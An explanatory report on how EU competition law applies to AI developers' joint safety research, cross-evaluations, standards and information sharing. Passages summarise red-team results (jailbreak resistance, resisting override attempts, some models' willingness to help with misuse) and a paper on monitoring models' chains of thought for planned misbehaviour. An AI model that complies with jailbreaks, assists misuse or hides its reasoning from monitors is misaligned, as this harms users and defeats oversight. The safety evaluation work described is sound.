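# How EU competition law treats joint research, standard setting and data exchange on safety among AI developers

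## The EU rules and the cooperation they apply to

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between firms that restrict competition, unless they meet four conditions. It applies to any company with activities or customers in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, so it covers the American and Chinese companies that build most of the leading AI models. Those companies compete to sell access to their models and to release better ones. They also test each other's models, discuss common standards and exchange information about threats to improve safety, and Article 101 sets the limits of that cooperation.

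The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, gives the fullest official account of those limits in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). The Guidelines cover cooperation between competitors, known as "horizontal" cooperation, and replaced a 2011 version.

### Cooperation on AI safety

Joint research is the broadest form of cooperation. Developers can pool computing power for safety experiments, or build a model together solely to test evaluation methods. Shared evaluations are narrower. Developers design tests for dangerous behaviour together, or run their own tests on each other's models, so that the results do not depend on one team's blind spots. Standards set out how to evaluate a model or govern its release. Developers can also exchange incident data, telling rivals about failures and near misses so that the rivals do not repeat them.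 *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes all of these forms. It also describes an agreement to pause development once a model crosses a danger threshold, which raises much harder legal questions.

In an early example from 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety evaluations on the other's models. They tested only publicly released models, which Felstead counts as a shortcoming because testing before release could catch more. Limiting the tests to released models also made the exercise legally easier, because a rival with access to an unreleased model may be able to infer the developer's commercial plans from it.

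The standing body for such work is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta were also members by late 2025. The Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information. Felstead notes that very few details of the agreement are public. This makes it hard for outsiders to assess under Article 101, because the assessment depends heavily on what data members exchange and who sees it.

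By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information for detecting "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor extracts a model's outputs to reproduce its abilities, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This exchange protects the three companies' commercial position as well as security, so a competition authority would have more reason to examine it closely than it would to examine a report of a safety failure.

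The rules are easier to test on a fictional market. In this one, customers in the EU buy access to general-purpose AI models from the developers below, and an evaluation institute works alongside those developers.

| Party | Share of the supposed EU market | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | Largest developer |
| B | 25% | Second-largest developer |
| C | 10% | Smaller developer |
| D | 4% | Developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run |
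| Others | 26% | All remaining developers together |
| E | None | Non-commercial institute that evaluates models |

### Whom Article 101 binds

Article 101 applies to "undertakings", which the European Commission, following the case law, defines as any entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal status and source of finance. Developers A to D plainly qualify. E is a non-profit, but if it sells evaluations to developers, it carries on an economic activity and is an undertaking for that purpose. If it is funded by grants and publishes its results for free, it has a good argument that it is not an undertaking.

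Companies under the same decisive control form a single undertaking, even when they have separate names and staff. Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind therefore cannot infringe Article 101 by agreeing with each other.

The prohibition also covers decisions by associations of undertakings, meaning bodies through which undertakings of the same general type coordinate their conduct on the market. Whether the Frontier Model Forum is such an association depends on what its members decide there. If it adopted a rule on when members may release models, it would be hard to argue that it was not one.

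Article 101 applies only if there is some form of coordination. An agreement requires only a "concurrence of wills" to cooperate, so a shared understanding is enough, even without a signed contract. In a concerted practice, firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This requires contact between the firms, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. Suppose developer A tells developer B at a safety workshop that it will hold back its next model until spring. B promises nothing but then moves its own launch to spring. If A's remark led B to do so, the two may have engaged in a concerted practice. Article 101 would not apply if B had delayed its launch for its own reasons, without any contact with A.

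For cooperation to be horizontal, the parties must also be competitors. Actual competitors are active on the same product market and in the same geographical area, as A, B, C and D are. A potential competitor is not yet active in that market but, without the agreement, would be likely to make the investment needed to enter within a short time. The length of that period depends on the case, and the Commission normally allows longer for a party to the agreement than for an outsider whose possible entry is supposed to constrain the parties. Its block exemption regulations use a limit of three years.

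A company is a potential competitor only if it has a realistic prospect of entering the market. Signs of this include a firm intention and the ability to enter, preparatory steps, and barriers that the company can overcome. Established firms' perceptions also matter, because a company they regard as a likely entrant can put pressure on them merely by existing. Employing people who could in theory train a general-purpose model does not by itself make E a potential competitor of A. A laboratory that has already trained such a model and is hiring a European sales team probably is a potential competitor, even before its first sale.

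### Object, effect and the four conditions

The assessment has two steps. The first, under Article 101(1), is to determine whether an agreement that can affect trade between Member States has the object or effect of restricting competition. Cooperation is a restriction by object if it is so harmful by its nature that an authority need not prove its effects. Price fixing is the standard example, and the EU courts interpret the category narrowly.

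A restriction by effect is unlawful only if it appreciably harms competition, or is likely to, compared with what would have happened without the agreement. The harm can be to price, output, quality, variety or innovation. Innovation matters most for AI developers, who compete largely by developing new models. The parties' market power also matters, though the European Commission requires less of it here than it does to find dominance under Article 102, which is a separate prohibition.

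If competitors together hold no more than 10% of every market that their agreement affects, the Commission treats any restriction as too slight to count, unless the object of the agreement is anti-competitive. No two of the named developers are within that limit, since even C and D together hold 14%, but D could rely on it in a project with another very small developer. An agreement above the limit is not presumed illegal, but the parties have to assess it on its facts.

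If a project does not restrict competition, a limit on one party's commercial freedom also escapes the prohibition when it is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims. Lawyers call such a limit an ancillary restraint. It is necessary only if the cooperation would be impossible without it, not merely harder or less profitable.

An agreement that does restrict competition, whether by object or by effect, can still be lawful under Article 101(3). The firms that rely on the exception must prove all four conditions:

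1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. The restrictions are indispensable to those gains.
3. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, enough at least to make up for the harm.
4. The agreement does not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Benefits are weighed against harm only at this second step. Under Article 101(1), developers cannot simply set the safety benefits they expect from a project against a loss of competition, although strong and specific benefits for competition can count against classing an agreement as a restriction by object.

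The third condition is hard to apply to safety work because the European Commission defines "consumers" as the parties' customers and later purchasers. A joint project that prevents a catastrophic accident would mostly benefit people who have never bought access to a model, and it is unclear how much their benefit counts. The Commission has addressed a similar problem in its chapter on sustainability agreements.

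An agreement that fails both steps is automatically void under Article 101(2), so no party can enforce it. The Commission can also fine the participants up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, and customers can sue for damages that may exceed the fine.

Article 101 applies in full when a government merely encourages competitors to regulate themselves for a public goal, so a minister who urges two AI developers to agree on safety measures gives them no protection from it. The article does not apply to conduct that national legislation requires, if that legislation leaves the firms no room to compete.

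### Law, guidance and self-assessment

Article 101 is binding law. The Commission, national competition authorities and national courts all apply it, and the Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on its meaning.

Block exemption regulations are also law. Each one treats a category of agreements as satisfying Article 101(3), so an agreement that meets the regulation's conditions needs no individual assessment. The most important one for safety research is Regulation 2023/1066, the R&D block exemption. For competitors, its conditions include a combined market share of no more than 25%. A and B have a combined share of 60%, far above that limit. An agreement outside a block exemption is not automatically unlawful, but it must go through the ordinary two-step assessment.

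The Guidelines have a lower legal rank. They set out how the Commission reads Article 101, and the Commission states in them that they do not affect the Court's interpretation. A company that follows them closely has good reason to expect that the Commission will not object, but a national court hearing a damages claim can still disagree. The Commission also says that they should not be applied mechanically as a checklist. This matters more to AI developers than to most companies, because the Guidelines cover research, standards and information exchange in general and contain no chapter on AI safety.

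Firms must judge for themselves whether their projects comply with these rules. Until 2004 they could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for an individual exemption. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the EU then abolished that procedure and now has no waiver to grant. Companies take legal advice and bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission can still offer informal guidance on novel questions, but this does not amount to clearance.

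### Whether the law deters cooperation

The most detailed study of AI cooperation under these rules, Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021), predates the current Guidelines. It tests fourteen proposed forms of cooperation against EU competition law and suggests ways to reduce the legal risk of each. Some are long-term commitments, such as the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which a developer would redistribute extraordinary profits from AI. The rest are nearer-term ways to build trust, including mutual monitoring, information exchange and standard setting.

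Hua and Belfield concluded that, with careful design, these strategies should not raise serious competition concerns. They set aside the question of whether competition law helps or hinders AI governance overall, and they wrote under the 2011 version of the Guidelines, so a developer today has to redo the analysis with the 2023 text. In support of their conclusion, they observe that AI companies compete on responsible development, which gives them a reason to invest in it. This argument can also count against their conclusion, because if companies compete on safety, an agreement that fixes a common level of safety can restrict that competition.

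They also warned that uncertainty could put companies off cooperating even if no authority ever opened a case. Felstead's argument about US law centres on this. He doubts that most safety cooperation is illegal. Cross-testing, incident reports and joint model development would probably pass the "rule of reason", the American test that weighs benefits against harm. But he argues that a company under commercial pressure may still decide that the cost of an investigation outweighs what it would gain from the project.

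A coordinated pause is different because US courts normally condemn agreements to limit output without examining their justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the commitment, notification and verification that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement exists. A developer that pauses alone avoids this legal problem but achieves little.

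The American analysis does not transfer directly, because in EU law the parties to any agreement can in principle seek to justify it under Article 101(3), even if it is a restriction by object. They would have to prove all four conditions. The last, that the agreement must not allow them to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned, would be hard to meet for a pause that covered most of the market.

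There is some evidence that developers hold back from cooperating, but nearly all of it consists of their own statements about US law. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how laboratories can collaborate on safety standards. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share about distillation and suggested that clearer rules would lead to more cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks. An article in Just Security accepts that uncertainty deters useful collaboration and supports a bipartisan bill to protect joint work on AI security risks.

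The fear of litigation has some basis. That same month, a US lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that may harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) explains that the companies had publicly supported slowing down, which the plaintiffs treat as a pact. The allegation is unproven, but the lawsuit shows that private claimants may act where an authority would not.

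Others think the companies overstate the obstacle. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed a bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want protection from rivals. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing US procedures leave more room for collective safety work than the dispute suggests. As of November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still asking contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law suffices or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

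The companies' conduct supports a modest version of the claim that legal uncertainty deters cooperation. Uncertainty may have made their cooperation shallower, but it has not stopped it. They carried out the 2025 joint evaluation and shared information through the Forum without any exemption. The Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks when OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, spoke about it in September 2026. There is no known documented case of a developer abandoning a safety project because of Article 101.

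No Commission decision or guidance on safety cooperation among AI developers had come to light by early December 2026. None had surfaced from the national competition authorities either, though this is weaker evidence because every Member State has its own authority and a decision would be easier to miss. Constantin reported that nobody had asked Brussels for anything similar when Amodei made his request in Washington. The closest thing to an official European view is a public remark by the EU's antitrust chief that competition in AI mitigates risk, covered in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The remark isn't binding, but it suggests that developers who argue that less rivalry would make AI safer will have to overcome the Commission's starting assumption.

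## Joint safety research that does not restrict competition

Much joint safety research is lawful without any weighing of benefits against harm, because it does not restrict competition. Chapter 2 of the European Commission's Guidelines describes several kinds of research agreement that generally fall outside Article 101(1). Developers whose project fits one of these descriptions need not prove that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3) or stay below the market-share limit in the R&D block exemption. This matters most to large developers such as A and B, because the smallest can often rely on the 10% threshold for minor agreements. Exceptions are possible, however, and a single clause can bring an otherwise harmless project under the prohibition.

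### What the parties study and what they do with it

Basic research generally does not restrict competition. The European Commission defines it as experimental or theoretical work done "primarily to acquire new knowledge of the underlying foundations of phenomena and observable facts". A study of why training sometimes produces deceptive behaviour fits this definition well, and because the definition says "primarily", the study could still qualify if it had useful by-products. Work on a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions serves safety more directly, but it falls outside the definition because the developers are building part of a product. A project therefore does not count as basic research just because it is called "safety research".

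Applied research can also fall outside Article 101(1) if the parties do not exploit the results jointly, that is, license, produce or market them together. The Commission says such agreements "rarely" restrict competition. They are likely to do so only if they restrict innovation competition, meaning rivalry in research and development, including for products that do not yet exist.

Suppose A and B develop a test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and each then uses the test as it likes. They sell nothing together, and each still decides alone what to train and when to release it. Most safety cooperation looks like this, so the rule is probably the most useful one for large competitors. It would protect A and B much less if they replaced their separate safety teams with a joint one, because that would leave one line of research instead of two.

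### Partners that do not compete

Research agreements between firms that do not compete with each other generally do not restrict competition, as long as none of the firms has market power. The European Commission defines market power as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for a time, or to keep output, quality, variety or innovation below it. A project between C and E would normally meet both conditions, since E sells no models and C has a tenth of the market.

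A project between A and E is less certain, because a 35% share may give A market power. The risk is foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of a market or denying them something they need to compete in it. If A's contract barred E from evaluating anyone else's models, and few other institutes had the same skills, C and D could lose access to credible evaluations.

Outsourcing works similarly. A firm hands research it used to do in-house to a university, research institute or specialised company that does not itself exploit research results. Such contracts usually transfer know-how, require the contractor to supply the results only to the firm, or both. A could outsource part of its testing for dangerous capabilities to E this way. Exclusive rights to the results of one project are much less likely to harm C and D than an exclusive claim on E's time. If A and B hired E together, they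 would still have an agreement between competitors and would need to rely on another rule.

### Framework memoranda

Developers may want to agree on a research agenda before they have a specific project. In Example 4 of Chapter 2, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum of understanding that contains a long-term research agenda, governance and monitoring rules, and a way to compensate a party when another exploits its results. The companies leave the research itself to separate, later agreements. The European Commission concludes that the memorandum does not restrict competition, because without a specific project it is impossible to tell whether the companies are competitors for the purposes of the agreement.

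An alignment research agenda signed by A, B and C should get the same treatment. The reasoning applies slightly less well to them because they all sell the same kind of product and most projects they might choose would concern it. But the companies in Example 4 are also leaders in a single field, and the Commission does not treat that as a problem. The agenda would lose this treatment if the memorandum itself bound the parties' conduct on the market, for example through a promise to delay releases until the models pass a joint test. Each later project also needs its own assessment.

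Public reports do not show whether the 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still at this general stage. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the three companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, but he was speaking in Washington during a debate about US law. The companies have also been planning a safety standards body and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A standards body goes beyond a research agenda, so the rules on standard setting also apply.

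### Two projects from 2025

The cross-evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August 2025 falls well within these rules. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, which outside developers use to access the models, and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, which an ordinary customer could not have arranged. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* call the exercise "simultaneous alignment assessments", which is accurate because each company ran its own tests and they created no joint product.

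OpenAI found that the two Claude models generally followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both matched OpenAI's o3, which had a perfect score, at protecting a secret password. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In tests for false statements, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.

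Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI probably learned little about each other's commercial plans from the tests. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the results came out, so Anthropic's findings concerned an older generation of OpenAI's models. Both companies published their results, so smaller rivals could learn from them too. The companies also expected the tests to help businesses choose between models, as VentureBeat reported, and better-informed customers usually strengthen competition.

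*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) involved more competitors but no testing of each other's models. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon co-wrote it with researchers from universities, non-profits and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, and a monitor can read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. The paper argues that this method is promising but fragile. Current models need written reasoning as a working memory for hard tasks, but changes in training could make that text less informative, and new architectures might let models reason without it.

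Most of the paper is a research agenda, but its recommendations to developers are more relevant to competition law. Korbak and colleagues urged developers to converge on standardised measures of monitorability, publish their scores and use them in decisions about training and deployment. They suggested, for example, that a developer might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Developers compete partly through their choice of architecture, so deciding this jointly would be risky under competition law.

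The paper avoids that problem because it leaves the decision to each developer. Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer might be justified in giving up some monitorability for much better alignment, and they warn that firm commitments to preserve chains of thought could hinder better safety methods. They also say they wrote as individuals and not necessarily for their institutions. This would help their employers show that they had made no agreement, but it would not protect those employers if they later promised each other to avoid certain architectures. Such a promise would restrict technical development, which the European Commission lists among the aims of cartels that use research as a cover.

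Later work can build on such a paper without contact between competitors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a way to measure two aspects of monitorability, legibility and coverage, with few resources. It includes a prompt that any generally capable language model can use to apply the measures.

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of cross-evaluation, in which they would stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contracts stage, and attributes the failure to a structural weakness in all voluntary safety agreements.

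### Work that a developer could not do alone

The European Commission says that competitors also generally do not restrict competition when they cooperate on a project that, for objective reasons, they could not carry out independently. Without the cooperation, there would be no separate projects to compete with each other. The obstacle can be limited technical capability or limited access to finance, skilled workers, technologies or other resources. C and D could rely on this rule if they pooled computing power for an experiment too large for either to run alone. The rule does not apply if the parties could have carried out the project with less stringent restrictions.

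Large developers can rarely argue that they are unable to do the research alone. A and B each have the money, computing power and staff to run a major evaluation or interpretability programme. A joint programme might be faster or cheaper, but that does not make either company unable to run its own. A also cannot claim to be unable because it chose to spend its research budget on something else.

Their best reply is that A cannot test B's unreleased model without B's permission, however large A's budget is. Even access to a released model depends on the developer's consent. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools the same month the two published their cross-evaluation. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models.

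Developers can also turn away public evaluators. Kelly (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, that the UK AI Security Institute was not expected to get access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models.

This reply works for tests on a rival's model, but it does not justify a joint research programme that A and B could each run on their own models. The reply also depends on how they define the project. If the aim is for A's staff to examine B's unreleased model, B has to give them access. But if any outside examiner would do, B could ask E, which has no competing product, and an authority could then argue that the parties had a less restrictive option.

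A and B would have to explain what a competitor's testers add. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests covered unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing, that OpenAI's own staff had not prioritised. But it also said that independent evaluators are particularly valuable for standardising this work, which strengthens the case for E. An obstacle that B could remove at any time also may not count as objective. A and B may not need to settle that point, since testing without joint exploitation rarely restricts competition.

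### Confidentiality and data inside a project

Even a harmless project usually limits what the parties may do. These limits are lawful if they are ancillary restraints, meaning that they are proportionate and the project would be impossible without them. The European Commission takes this strict impossibility test from the Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *MasterCard*.

Suppose A gives B's testers access to an unreleased model, on condition that they keep what they learn confidential and use it only for the tests. Without these terms, B could use what its testers learned to compete with A, so the terms are very likely ancillary. They must still be proportionate, so the duty of confidentiality should not cover information that has become public or stop B from studying the same risks in its own models.

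If A also asked B not to release a competing model for six months, that term would fail the test of objective necessity, because the testers could do their work just as well without it. It would fail even if A refused to go ahead without the promise.

The same test applies to data. If joint research falls outside Article 101(1), so does the exchange of information needed to carry it out, provided that the parties exchange no more than is proportionate. In a test of A's unreleased model, the limits on what they may exchange might be as follows.

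| What A gives B's testers | Can they run the tests without it? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model, with some safeguards relaxed | No | Ancillary |
| A description of the safeguards under test | Usually not | Ancillary if limited to those safeguards |
| Records of earlier failures | Often | Depends on the test |
| The planned release date | Yes, if A sets a deadline for results | Needs separate assessment |
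| Training costs, prices or customer names | Yes | Needs separate assessment |

An exchange that fails the test may still be lawful, either because it does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions of Article 101(3). But the 2025 cross-evaluation makes it harder to argue that such projects need a great deal of data, because OpenAI ran all its tests on the Claude models through a public API.

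A confidentiality clause stops B from telling outsiders about A's model, but B's own managers can still learn about it. A can reduce this risk by sharing its data only with a clean team, a small group inside B that works apart from the commercial staff. The more commercially sensitive the evaluation results are, the more protection A needs.

### Interpretability research by A and B

Interpretability research is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Suppose A and B set up a joint team to find out how models represent goals. They publish every result and all their code immediately, sell nothing together and remain free to do similar research alone or with others.

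This is basic research, so it generally falls outside Article 101(1) despite the parties' combined share of 60%. Publication removes most of the risk of foreclosure because C and D receive the results too, though the definition of basic research does not require it. A and B could each have done the work alone, but the "could not do it alone" rule does not apply to basic research.

The developers should still keep team members from learning about each other's unreleased models during experiments, which they could do by working on D's open-weight model. They should also keep their own interpretability programmes running, especially if few other groups study the same problem.

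Suppose the team discovers that its method also identifies parts of a model that contribute almost nothing, so that developers can train an equally capable model for 20% less. This discovery does not make the earlier research unlawful, but the European Commission says that the assessment may change if the facts change materially. Once A and B tell the team to develop the cheaper training method, the work's main purpose is to improve a technology they use to compete, so it is no longer basic research, even if it still produces safety benefits.

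The legal position then depends on what A and B do with the method. If they publish it and each applies it separately, they still do not exploit it jointly. The main concern would be innovation competition, because A and B might otherwise have competed to cut training costs. If they publish only the safety findings and agree not to license the training method to anyone else, the two largest developers gain a cost advantage that C and D may be unable to match. Selling licences together would count as joint exploitation, so the "rarely" rule would no longer apply, although the Commission considers foreclosure unlikely when the parties cooperate only in licensing to third parties.

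A and B would take the greatest legal risk by promising not to use the cheaper method for commercial models. They might promise this in good faith, to avoid speeding up the race to build more powerful systems. But they would be limiting the use of a technology they had developed together, and the European Commission cites limits on improving such a technology as an example of how firms can use a research agreement to run a cartel.

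A and B can prepare for such a discovery in their original contract. The contract can restrict the joint team to interpretability, require it to publish all its findings, including commercially useful ones, and leave each company to develop those separately. A and B would give up any gains from working together on cheaper training, but they would continue to compete on it.

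## Relevant markets and market shares for AI developers

The shares given for developers A to D are calculated as if access to general-purpose AI models were a single market. Real developers have to work out which markets they are in, and this can determine whether a project qualifies for an exemption. If businesses buy coding tools separately from other AI products, a developer with 10% of all model sales may hold a quarter of the coding tools market.

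Market definition matters mainly for restrictions by effect. The Commission usually skips it for cartels and other restrictions by object, so developers who fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that their market shares are small.

### How the Commission defines a market

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) explains how to define a market. A product market contains all the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. "Product" includes services and technologies, and technologies have markets of their own when their owners license or sell them separately. A geographic market is an area where competitive conditions are similar enough to assess together and appreciably different from those elsewhere.

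The Commission defines a market mainly by what customers would switch to if a supplier's terms got worse. It starts with the product in question and adds substitutes until a hypothetical monopolist of the whole group could profitably raise prices by a small but lasting amount, normally 5% to 10%. Suppose every company that sells model access through an API raised its prices by 10%. If enough customers switched to running open-weight models on their own servers to make the increase unprofitable, the market would have to include those models. If the increase remained profitable, API access would be a market by itself.

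The Commission rarely has the data to run this test exactly, and it is not required to. It also looks at companies' internal documents, records of customers won and lost, and what customers did when a product became unavailable. Where an AI developer's customers go during an outage could give it some evidence of which services they see as substitutes, although customers who switch during an outage might not switch over a small price increase.

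Similar features do not determine whether two products belong to the same market. The Commission has treated bananas as a separate market from other fresh fruit, but put trains and flights between Brussels and London in the same market. Two AI models with equal benchmark scores may therefore be poor substitutes, and a chatbot may compete closely with a coding tool despite looking quite different.

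Suppliers' ability to switch production can also widen a market, but only if most of them could switch quickly and at negligible extra cost. The Commission accepted this for grades of stainless steel, which mills could make on the same equipment. It takes a different view of cheese, because a producer of one type may need considerable time and money to start selling another. AI developers have a stronger case than cheese producers, since one general-purpose model can answer questions, write code and summarise documents. But a competitive coding product may also need specialised training, software that connects it to customers' systems, and a sales team. If those require significant investment, the Commission would not widen the market on this ground.

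The European Commission does not treat companies' claims to compete in a global AI market as decisive. If suppliers can set different terms for customers in different places, it usually defines the market by where the customers are. An American developer's sales to EU customers then count toward its market share even if the model runs on servers in Virginia. In its case on Google's Android software, the Commission found a worldwide market excluding China, where regulation limited Google's activities. Developers sell broadly the same models worldwide, which supports a similar definition for AI. Differences in regulation, release dates or prices would support defining a European market.

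The Commission can leave the market definition open if its conclusion would be the same under every plausible definition. Developers can do the same when they assess their own agreements. If C and D stay below a market-share threshold in every market that an authority might reasonably choose, they do not need to decide which market is the correct one.

### Free products, innovation and fast change

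The price test does not work for a free chatbot, because a 10% increase on a price of zero is still zero. In the Android case, the Commission instead asked whether customers would switch after a small but significant and lasting loss of quality. For a chatbot, this might mean slower answers or tighter limits on use. The EU's General Court accepted this approach in 2022 and did not require a precise measure of the loss. The test therefore depends more on judging evidence than on calculation, so competent lawyers may reach different answers.

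A relevant market can include products that are not yet on sale. The European Commission may place a product under development in an existing market if its intended use and likely substitutes are clear enough. If A is building a model to replace its current one, the new model would probably belong to the same market. A product under development may instead form a new market with its own substitutes. In the pharmaceutical merger *AbbVie/Allergan*, the Commission identified a plausible market for a class of drugs that no company yet sold.

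When research is too early to link to any product, the Commission may look for the boundaries within which companies compete to innovate, as it did in the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. It examined price competition between their crop-protection products in national markets, but it examined competition to discover new active ingredients over a much wider area. By the same reasoning, A and B could compete for customers in a European market and for research breakthroughs worldwide.

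A developer must still measure its present market position even when the market is changing fast. The Commission takes expected changes in a market's structure into account only if reliable evidence shows that they are sufficiently likely, and an assumption that current trends will continue is not enough. A could not disregard its 35% share just because AI products become outdated quickly. When the Commission assesses A's market power, A could still argue that customers switch often and that its share has been falling.

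### What the Commission has said about AI

The Commission's statements about AI markets differ in legal weight. An early one, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024), is a policy brief by Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, three members of the Commission's competition staff, and does not necessarily reflect its official position. Drawing on about 120 contributions from companies, academics, authorities and others, they describe generative AI as a sector made up of several markets. Their examples include chips, cloud infrastructure, data licensing, productivity software, "specific chatbot services" and "specific mobile phone digital assistant services". They add that the list does not prejudge how markets would be defined in any actual case.

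The brief also identifies two trends that make market shares harder to measure. Google, Amazon and Microsoft offer models together with cloud services and applications. Such a company may use its model in its own product without selling access to it, and shares based on access sales would omit that use. Developers were also racing to make small models that run on phones without an internet connection. Whether these belong in the same market as larger cloud models depends on how many customers would accept them as a replacement.

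EU merger decisions have so far been more useful for their methods of defining markets than for any definition of an AI market. The Commission's clearance of Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai in December 2024 concerned chips and the software that manages their workload, so it gives little guidance on how to divide AI models into markets.

The Commission's case against Meta concerns AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta barred general-purpose AI assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach WhatsApp users, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, on WhatsApp. It let rivals back in March 2026 for a fee. Schrepel (2026), in *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, puts the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country. The Commission regarded the fee as equivalent to a ban, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore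 free access during its investigation.

According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta has "at first sight" been dominant since at least January 2023 in a market for consumer communication applications in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). This finding concerns WhatsApp and does not mean that Meta AI is dominant. The Commission also found an urgent risk of serious damage to competition in what it calls a "growing market for general-purpose AI assistants".

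These findings have more weight than the preliminary views that the Commission sent to Meta in February and April 2026, because they support a binding order. They are still provisional. The order can last only until June 2029, and the Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that Meta has said it will appeal.

The Commission issued the order partly because the market was moving quickly. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) warned that the market could "tip" before the investigation ended, leaving a leader that rivals could no longer challenge. She named ChatGPT, Perplexity, Luzia and Poke among the assistants that Meta had shut out. This suggests that the Commission sees large developers and small start-ups as competitors for the same users, regardless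 of who trained the underlying model.

In July 2026 the Commission also ordered Google to give rival assistants equal access to features of Android devices. According to Hausfeld, the Commission considers Google's Gemini "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices". This is a prediction and does not establish Gemini's current market share. The Commission issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, a separate law for the largest online platforms, and market definitions under other laws do not determine the relevant market under Article 101.

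### Four candidate markets

Consumer assistants have the strongest official support as a separate market. Individuals use them directly, often for free, and could not easily use an API instead. In its order against Meta, the Commission treats general-purpose assistants as a market, at least provisionally. The market's boundary is less clear, because search engines increasingly answer the same questions, and Kowalski and colleagues list chatbots and phone assistants separately. If advertising pays for an assistant, the Commission may also have to decide whether users and advertisers belong to one market or two.

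Model access for developers is probably a separate market from consumer assistants. Its customers are businesses that build their own products on a model, and they typically pay for the amount of text it processes. A chatbot subscription would not meet their needs. The boundaries of this market are harder to define. Some customers need the most capable model available, while others want a cheap one for simple tasks. A developer might argue that both kinds of model belong to one market because a chain of close substitutes links them, but the European Commission has generally rejected such arguments on the facts. The market could still be wider than API sales, because some businesses run open-weight models themselves.

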